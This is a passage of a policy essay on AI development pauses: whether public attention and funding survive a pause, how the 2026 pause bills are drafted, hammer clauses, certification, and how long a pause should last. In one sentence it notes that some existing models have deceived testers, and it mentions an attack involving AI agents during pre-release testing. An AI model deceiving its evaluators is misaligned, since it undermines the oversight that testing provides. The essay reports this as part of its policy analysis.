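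The money at stake is a more serious difference. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues wrote that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. In April 1976, when the guidelines were almost finished, Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the technology. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The GM case partly supports this, since companies and exporting countries fought that halt, but governments still kept it going for years.

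American officials could also enforce the DNA rules and both gain-of-function pauses by withholding public money. Frontier AI developers raise their own money, so a government would need a law or an agreement before it could pause their work.

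## How attention and money hold up during a pause

A government that imposes a pause has to pay inspectors, staff regulators and continue diplomatic negotiations for years. Political interest in AI has often followed alarming new models and accidents that happened while companies were testing them. If a pause stops new models, politicians may no longer be alarmed, and the work of regulation and diplomacy could lose support during the time the pause provides for it.

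Public concern about nuclear war faded in the early 1960s, although the weapons remained. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. In between, the 1963 treaty had moved testing underground, where it continued without producing mushroom clouds or spreading much fallout. Better relations with the Soviet Union also contributed, as did the Vietnam War, which soon gave protesters another subject. Interest returned in the early 1980s, nearly 20 years later.

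### Why interest fades

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts worry about a problem that the public hasn't noticed. A dramatic event then alarms people, who expect a quick solution. Next they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, and another problem replaces the first. But Downs thought that agencies founded while enthusiasm is high usually survive its decline, and that the problem keeps getting more attention than it did before the cycle began.

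The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a "policy window" opens when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. It can close because the event that opened it has passed, key people leave office, or officials feel that they have dealt with the problem. A pause in AI development could easily make them feel this way, even though it only postpones the danger.

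### How quickly it fades

Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February, according to FOX 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing in February to 8% in April, then fell to 3% in July. The war had not ended by then, since CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* still described its outcome as uncertain in November. The share naming immigration fell from 20% in February to 8% in May, then rose to 12% in July.

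People's behaviour changes more slowly than their answers to pollsters. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities hit by large floods rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then took around nine years to fall back to its old level.

Legislators also respond to disasters, though not always as campaigners hope. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state where it happened over the following year. In states with Republican legislatures, however, it led to 75% more laws loosening gun controls. An AI accident could similarly produce more legislation without strengthening oversight.

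Most of the work proposed for an AI pause is preparation, and governments have another reason to neglect it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

### Money for the next pandemic

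After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress greatly expanded a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) programme that pays state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. The table shows what Congress gave the programme in its regular budgets, with an adjustment for consumer prices.

| Financial year | Regular budget | Value compared with 2003, after inflation |
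|---|---|---|
| 2003 | About $940 million | 100% |
| 2016 | $660 million | 54% |
| 2020 (set before COVID-19) | $675 million | 51% |
| 2021 | $695 million | 50% |
| 2022 | $715 million | 48% |
| 2023 | $735 million | 47% |
| 2024 | $735 million | 46% |

The cuts came gradually. In 2016 officials also borrowed about $44 million from the programme to fight the Zika virus while Congress argued over emergency funds.

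During the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans, Congress spent far more, including $47.8 billion for testing, contact tracing and similar measures in one March 2021 law. But this was emergency money, and the programme's regular budget hardly changed. Four years after the pandemic, that budget was worth about 10% less, after inflation, than just before it.

Plans for larger permanent spending fell far short of their funding targets. In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion programme of pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, and Congress never funded anything close to it. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international finance. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, had raised roughly $2 billion by mid-2024.

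The CDC programme's funding took about 18 years to lose half its real value. In the earlier model of fading effort, a team whose effort halved that slowly would finish a three-year job only about ten weeks late. If effort instead faded as quickly as Americans' concern about the Middle East war did between April and July, the team would never do more than about three months' work in total. So a pause could be quite productive if regulators and inspectors already had regular budgets when it began, but much less so if they were still waiting for new money.

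This is only one programme, and it may have been unusually durable because every state received some of the money. Programmes that Congress abolished don't leave 20 years of data to study.

### Attention to AI since 2023

News coverage of AI has come in bursts. JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream media between January 2022 and July 2025. The main peaks were in January 2023 (after the launch of ChatGPT), May 2023, and early 2024. It doesn't list a comparable peak in the following year and a half, although companies kept releasing better models, so new models alone evidently don't guarantee attention.

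Federal politics followed much the same path. Two months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that AI needed regulation. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and that autumn Senator Chuck Schumer held nine forums with experts and industry leaders. The early burst of interest had passed by the time his group published its recommendations in May 2024, and Congress didn't turn them into a comprehensive law.

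State legislators, by contrast, took up more AI bills. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, while the number enacted rose from 99 to 144. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, counts only bills affecting private companies and reports 86 in 2023, 589 in 2025 and at least 240 by 1 February 2026. Although many of these bills concern chatbots, fake images or hiring rather than frontier models, they show that legislators can keep working on AI after news coverage has fallen from its peak. State legislators may have been making up for federal inaction, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes record numbers of state laws alongside a federal shift towards deregulation.

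An impressive new model can also make politicians want to speed up AI development. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at a lower reported cost. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and much of the American debate turned to beating China. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris the following month that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

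The incidents of 2026 revived interest in safety, at least among people close to the industry. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post by someone who had favoured a pause, describes the attack on Hugging Face as the event that ended researchers' optimism. The post reports that Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and was surprised that more people didn't react as he did. Within months, employees at AI labs had asked for tools to slow development, Amodei had called for pacing, and AI had become an election issue.

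Most Americans still had other priorities. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category closest to AI is the advancement of computers and technology. No more than 1% of respondents named a problem in that category in any month from April to September 2026, including the two months after the attack. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but probably not enough to make AI a leading concern.

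Worry about AI has been far steadier. About half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about it since 2023, in quiet months as well as busy ones. This fits Downs's idea that attention falls back after a peak, but to a higher level than before. It also means there is little intense public attention for a pause to destroy. The interest of legislators, officials and company leaders is more vulnerable, because they respond to particular events.

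### Public budgets and private gifts

Like the CDC programme, Britain's AI Security Institute has regular funding that may shrink slowly. Its much smaller American counterpart depends on what Congress decides each year. During a pause, a member of Congress could ask why the government needed more people to test frontier models when nobody was building new ones. Testers could study existing models in depth, but that case would be harder to make without a recent scare.

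Philanthropists pay for much of the independent research on AI safety and governance. This money depends less on public attention than on the interests and wealth of a few donors. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A committed donor can keep funding unfashionable work for decades.

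Relying on so few donors is also risky, because a donor's money can disappear for reasons unrelated to public interest in AI. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which committed about $160 million in its first months, partly for work on AI. His exchange collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised.

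A pause could reduce donations from people whose wealth comes from AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is presumably in the company's shares. If a long pause cut the share price, they would have less to give. But the shares rose on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's short delay.

### Safety teams and company profits

Companies pay their safety teams from revenue and investors' money. Even without a pause, a company may not keep its promises to these teams. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

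A slowdown might leave companies with more money. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion (27%) went to serving uses that brought in revenue, and the other $6.5 billion or so went to training, research, free users and other things. The article argues that slower development could improve the company's profit margin and let it concentrate on earning money from its existing models.

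Anthropic would save less than $6.5 billion by pausing, because it would still serve free users and safety research also needs computing power. Companies often commit to buying computing capacity years ahead, so Anthropic might still have to pay for capacity after stopping a training run. Competitors who hadn't paused might eventually offer similar models more cheaply, and Anthropic would then earn less from its own. Its managers could also give the extra profit to shareholders or save it for a larger training run after the pause.

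Companies that depend on new investment would have a harder time. According to Világgazdaság, OpenAI may spend up to $45 billion more than it takes in this year. Investors accept losses like that because they expect much more valuable models later. A one-year pause with a firm end date might not change that expectation, but an open-ended one could make it hard for OpenAI to raise money for anything, including safety.

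### The market after the elections

In November, investors gave a rough idea of the cost of a slowdown. On the Thursday after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%, NDTV reports. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that losses among the 100 companies in one leading technology index were on course to exceed $2 trillion. Investors feared that Democrats would obstruct data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028.

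Higher interest rates contributed as well as politics, because they had already made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to borrow. Világgazdaság reports that companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose by more than five percentage points in three months.

The first reaction to the election was more mixed. *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026) reports that shares in the largest cloud companies held up on the Wednesday because investors hoped slower construction would restrain the companies' spending. The shares fell the next day, though by much less than those of the chip makers. A company with large profits from other businesses can afford to build less, but one that has borrowed to build data centres needs customers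 to keep renting more chips.

These falls were a reaction to possible limits on construction, so they don't show what a pause in training would do while data centres kept opening. A training pause would reduce demand for chips, but customers would still need many of them to run existing models. The pause could cause a financial crisis if lenders had counted on continued growth. Voters would then have a more urgent problem than AI, and legislators would have less money for new agencies.

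A financial crisis would also strengthen the case for ending the pause early. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment is expected to cool next year anyway. That could leave companies with less to lose from a slowdown, but also less money for safety.

### Why interest might last

Public attention might instead survive a pause, because existing AI systems would continue to make mistakes, help criminals and change workplaces. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of American workers worry about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The share had risen from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, and it stayed close to that level in 2025 rather than falling back. If employers kept adopting AI during a pause, it might well rise again.

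Local opposition doesn't depend on new models either. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans strongly oppose one. During a pause in training, people would still see data centres going up nearby. Their opposition could keep AI on the political agenda, though it wouldn't necessarily help a regulator hire engineers or a diplomat negotiate inspections.

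Accidents might become less common during a pause. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing the abilities of advanced models, and a pause might reduce that kind of testing. It would also give companies time to fix the weaknesses they had found. A successful pause could therefore lead to fewer of the scares that keep people interested in it, though criminals using existing models would probably still cause some.

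A pause would also give some groups a reason to defend it. Inspectors and auditors would gain jobs, developers who were behind could catch up, and workers might get more secure employment. Leading laboratories, chip makers and lenders would have reasons to oppose it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that American reforms lasted best when they created groups that benefited from them and led businesses to invest in the new arrangements. The 1986 tax reform largely failed to do this, and Congress steadily put back the kind of exemptions the reform had removed.

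*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reproduces a conversation in which antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, predicts that businesses threatened by AI would use a pause to protect themselves, and that politics would make the pause almost impossible to end. Antra also expects people to start evading a ban on training within three to four years. The conversation was casual and offers little evidence for these forecasts. But the warning about businesses is plausible, because a company protected from AI competition would want the pause to last whether or not the work it was meant for was finished.

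The groups that want to end a pause would probably be better organised at first, because they know exactly what they are losing, while most people who gain from lower risks won't notice the benefit. Lobbying by both sides would keep politicians interested in the pause, but it could also use up the time that the pause was meant to give officials.

### Which evidence would settle it

The most useful test would separate the effect of new models from that of other AI news. Researchers could compare months that had a major model release but no serious incident to months when an existing product caused serious harm but there was no major release. If news coverage, hearings and bills rose as much in the months without a release, a pause would do less damage to political interest. The attack on Hugging Face involved existing agents but happened during pre-release testing, so it doesn't separate the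 two effects.

Budgets may be a better measure of support for oversight than news coverage. If the British institute receives and spends the extra £120 million that ministers promised it in October, and Congress gives the American centre more money after the current alarm has passed, oversight doesn't need a steady stream of frightening new models to stay funded. If the money disappears after a few quiet months while development continues, a pause probably wouldn't preserve it.

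An actual pause would provide the best evidence. By the end of its first year, researchers could check whether agencies had filled their posts, legislators had approved funding for a second year, and companies had kept staff on their assigned work. Polls would be less informative, since a majority can keep supporting a pause while nobody uses the time.

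## Writing a pause so that its time is used

A law can give particular people a reason to finish particular work during a pause, even though it can't keep the public interested in AI. Anyone drafting a pause has to choose how long it lasts, what ends it, who certifies the ending, how to fund the work, and what happens if the work is late. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 settle only some of these points.

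### Date, task or finding of safety

| What ends the pause | What speaks for it | What can go wrong | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Everyone can plan, and nobody has to certify anything | The date arrives with the work unfinished | People who want development to resume |
| A finished task | People who want development to resume have a reason to get the task done | Officials do the task badly or never finish it | People who want the pause to last |
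| A finding of safety | It deals with the danger itself | Nobody can prove safety, so the pause never ends | People who want the pause to last |

If a pause ends on a fixed date, a company that dislikes regulation only has to wait, while legislators who want more time have to pass another law. Oversight can also expire. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill that would give officials 90 days to start a programme for evaluating advanced AI and would end the programme after seven years.

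A finding of safety is more practical if it answers a narrow question. A law could require testing whether skilled outsiders with three months and full access can still get a model to help with a biological weapon, rather than whether the model is safe. Testers could answer that narrower question, although a later attacker might do better than they did.

A drafter can also have the pause end when a task is finished or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Suppose a regulator could be ready in two years if companies cooperated. With a five-year limit, cooperating could shorten the pause by three years. With a limit of two and a half years, cooperating would shorten it by only six months, and the companies might prefer to wait and face a weaker regulator.

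### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders introduced this bill on 23 September, and Representative Casar the House version the next day. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a level GPT-4 probably passed. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used the looser phrase "up and running".

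An advantage of this exit condition is that people who wanted AI development to resume would need the department to succeed. President Trump, for example, opposes licensing AI models, and his executive order rules out compulsory permits for developing or distributing them, according to National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). But under this bill, he could restart frontier development only by setting up a department to approve it.

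Supporters of the pause could stall instead. Senators could refuse to confirm a secretary or fund the staff. Large agencies always have some vacancies, so opponents of AI could also argue in court that the department still wasn't fully staffed. A drafter could avoid much of this by specifying a number, such as 200 technical staff, and asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to count them.

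The rules could take longer than the hiring. The 16 rules examined in the GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. An administration in a hurry could go much faster by issuing weak rules. A court might also strike the rules down after the pause ended, so the law should state whether the pause would then resume.

Two other features could affect how well people use the time. The Standard reports that companies couldn't modify or fine-tune covered models during the pause. This would stop them from adding capabilities through post-training, but might also stop them from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault. A regulator could approve such repairs, but the new department wouldn't be ready yet, so an existing body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to approve them.

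Some models might also stay banned after the pause ends. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill separately bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Some existing models have deceived testers. A company that expected its models to remain illegal would have little reason to help the department finish its rules.

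The bill's penalties include prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break or evade the pause. The sponsors' summary lists no penalty or fallback if officials take too long.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced this bill in March, and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) announced its House version in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, but they could keep training models in existing ones.

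Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), work could resume only after Congress had enacted one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers benefit from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and share the wealth it creates;
- new or upgraded data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, need local approval, get no subsidies and create union jobs.

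One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. This is useful because nobody could argue about whether the moratorium was over, but it makes the list of conditions much weaker than it looks. A later Congress could change the law and end the moratorium without meeting any of them.

A committee chair, 41 senators or the president could each stall the necessary laws. The bill sets no deadline for them, assigns nobody to draft them and provides no money. Amazon's moratorium on police face recognition also relied on Congress to act, but a freeze on data centres would hurt companies with much more influence. Those companies would certainly press Congress, though possibly for a one-page repeal instead of several long and difficult laws, since both would need the same votes.

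The bill requires the energy secretary to publish a report every three months on 11 subjects for each data centre, including water use, noise and wages. The reports would not have to cover progress towards the laws that would end the moratorium.

### What happens in January

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, as all unpassed bills do. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but they will get new numbers and start again in committee. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wants a pause at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports.

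Rival proposals will lapse too. They include the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democratic committee chairs can now give it hearings, but it is still unlikely to become law soon. The sponsors therefore probably have time to improve the text, and January is a convenient moment because they have to reintroduce the bills then anyway.

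### Hammer clauses

A hammer clause sets a strict rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Congress used several in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which became law on 8 November 1984. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been slow to regulate hazardous waste. An earlier law had given it until April 1978 to write the main rules, but it took until May 1980.

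The 1984 law required the EPA to decide how companies must treat various wastes before disposing of them on land. If the agency failed to set a standard for a particular waste in time, companies would face restrictions or a complete ban on disposing of that waste on land. The same law also set ordinary deadlines with no such automatic consequence, so the two types can be compared.

| Deadline | What the EPA had to do | What would happen if it was late | Result |
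|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1986 | Write rules for businesses producing small amounts of waste | Minimum rules in the law would apply | Published a week early |
| 8 November 1986 | Set standards for solvents and dioxins | Ban on land disposal | Issued a day early |
| 8 March 1987 | Improve its test for toxic waste | Nothing automatic | Three years late |
| 8 May 1987 | Control air pollution from waste sites | Nothing automatic | First rules three years late |
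| 8 August 1988 | Set standards for the first third of the remaining listed wastes | Restrictions on landfill | Met for some wastes; restrictions applied to the others |
| 8 May 1990 | Finish the remaining standards | Ban on land disposal | Signed on the last day |

The EPA met the deadlines backed by a complete ban but missed the two ordinary deadlines by about three years. The threat of a ban gives the affected companies a strong reason to want the agency to finish, and officials don't want to be responsible for a sudden ban. This evidence comes from only one agency and one law, and the EPA may have met some deadlines by taking staff off other work.

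Meeting a deadline also didn't mean companies stopped disposing of the waste. The law let the EPA postpone a ban by up to two years if there wasn't enough treatment capacity, and the agency did this for dioxins and some solvents. A hammer that gets rules published on time also doesn't ensure they are good. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the final set of standards.

An AI pause that lasts until a regulator has issued rules already works somewhat like a hammer, since companies stay under the strict default until officials finish. The drafter could choose a different default:

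- The pause could end if the regulator was late. This would limit the cost of bureaucratic delay, but companies would gain from causing that delay.
- The pause could continue. Companies would then press for the work to be finished, but supporters of a permanent halt would have a reason to obstruct it.
- Simple rules in the law itself could take over, as with the rules for small producers of waste. Development could restart under a fixed limit on training compute and a 90-day wait before companies used a new model in AI research, and the limit would stay until the regulator replaced it.

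Simple fallback rules look best where legislators can agree on them. They would be too strict for some models and too loose for others, so both sides would benefit from a working regulator.

### Who certifies, and who pays

Companies are poor judges of when to stop or restart. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they couldn't operate safely, and accuses both companies of taking no meaningful steps to honour them. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, but OpenAI had decided for itself when to resume.

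The regulator doing the work knows the most about it, but would be assessing its own performance. Auditors like the GAO can check whether posts have been filled and rules exist, though they can't easily evaluate a frontier model. Outside evaluators could do that, but many depend on AI companies for access or money.

An October bill proposes dividing these roles in emergencies. According to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report citing Reuters and Politico, AI companies could pay the evaluators if the fee didn't depend on their findings. Evaluators who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, but only a judge could order the company to stop. This would protect companies from a hostile official. But if a judge also had to approve the end of a pause, either side could delay the end by appealing.

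It would be better to split the decision to end the pause. Auditors could certify the parts that can be counted, a technical panel that publishes its reasoning could certify the tests, and Congress could keep the power to overrule both.

The work also needs funding. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft from this summer would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2027 to 2029, about ten times what it gets now. But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it, and legislators would still have to approve the budget. Annual budgets keep officials answerable to Congress but make it easy to underfund an agency once interest fades. If Congress provided three years' money in the law that started the pause, the agency could at least hire people with the next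 year's pay already funded.

Fees from industry could also fund the regulator. Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 in return for targets on how quickly it reviews new medicines, and reviews became much faster. A fee for each new AI model would raise almost nothing during a pause, so a levy on computing or construction would work better. A 0.1% levy on the $145 billion that Meta may spend on capital projects this year would raise $145 million. But a regulator paid by the industry may become reluctant to refuse its requests.

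Companies could also contribute people. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Once those thresholds were crossed, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would give engineers useful work instead of leaving them to prepare for the end of the pause. Such a shift is harder to police than a ban on training, and Fist and colleagues aren't certain that this kind of pacing would do more good than harm.

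### Is a decade the right length?

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China approach superintelligence over about a decade. It gives three reasons not to plan on much longer: agreements collapse, hidden projects catch up, and hardware improves.

Small yearly risks add up. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. With a yearly risk of 10%, the chances would be 35% and 12%.

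How much a secret project could achieve during a pause depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could do as much after about four years as all the world's chips could do on the first day of the pause. If the halving took 20 months, the project would need about ten years. The forecasters estimate that gaining a decisive advantage would take more than a decade, which is longer because rivals would be improving too. Their estimate is more plausible if the agreement also slows research on algorithms.

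Better chips also make training runs easier to hide. If chips doubled in speed every two and a half years, a training run that needs 100,000 of them today would need about 6,000 after ten years, even without better algorithms. Inspectors could more easily miss a building that holds only 6,000 chips.

People who want a longer halt can reply that these are reasons to strengthen enforcement. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would restrict both large training runs and research on dangerous algorithms. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. If making superintelligence safe takes 20 years, a ten-year agreement will end too early however well negotiators write it. But policing research means watching what scientists study and publish, which is much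 more intrusive than counting chips.

The first argument for a shorter pause comes from Bostrom, who says that delay leads to deaths and soon adds little safety. A shorter pause would also be easier to sustain politically. A ten-year agreement starting in 2027 would have to last through three American presidential elections, and the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal after one.

A decade is therefore a reasonable guess at how long a strong agreement might hold, but it would be too long for a pause that America legislated alone, because Chinese developers would probably catch up well before it expired. A domestic pause would work better if it lasted a year or two, with renewals tied to specific work. The governments that froze Iran's nuclear programme extended the freeze in this way. But frequent renewals invite lobbying and make it harder for agencies and companies to plan.

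### Signs of wasted time

Some problems would show within a year. The thresholds below are judgements, and a government could adjust them to the length of the pause.

| Work | Bad signs at six months | Bad signs at twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | It has no permanent head and has published no draft rules | Half its technical posts are empty, or it has no budget for the second year |
| Laboratory security | No outside team has tried to steal a model's weights | A second team succeeds as easily as the first |
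| Verification | Neither government has let the other take a monitoring device apart | No prototype is running in a working data centre |
| Diplomacy | Negotiators have no date for their next meeting | They have no shared draft, even one full of disputed passages |
| Software repair | The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing as fast as before | Maintainers patch no more flaws each week than when the pause began |
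| Schools and workplaces | Nobody has started a trial of new examinations or training | Trials have produced results, but no school or employer has changed anything |

The amount of work remaining is a better measure of progress than the number of meetings, reports and strategies, because officials can produce plenty of those without getting closer to finishing the job. Suppose officials say at the start that a job will take 24 months. If they say half a year later that 24 months remain, they have made no progress. If they say 21 months remain, they are working at half the planned speed and, at that pace, will need about four years in total.

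The behaviour of companies and legislators can also show whether the time is being used. If a developer moves its security engineers back to preparing the next training run six months before the pause is due to end, it probably regards the security work as finished or unimportant, and an outside test would show which. If legislators hold more hearings on whether to end the pause than on the work it was meant to allow, the agencies are likely to be dividing their time the same way.

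Work during a pause can be on schedule even when nothing visible happens for months, as when a treaty is awaiting ratification or a school's first pupils are still taking a new course. Officials should therefore publish the expected date of each step before the pause begins, so that observers can tell a planned wait from a missed deadline.
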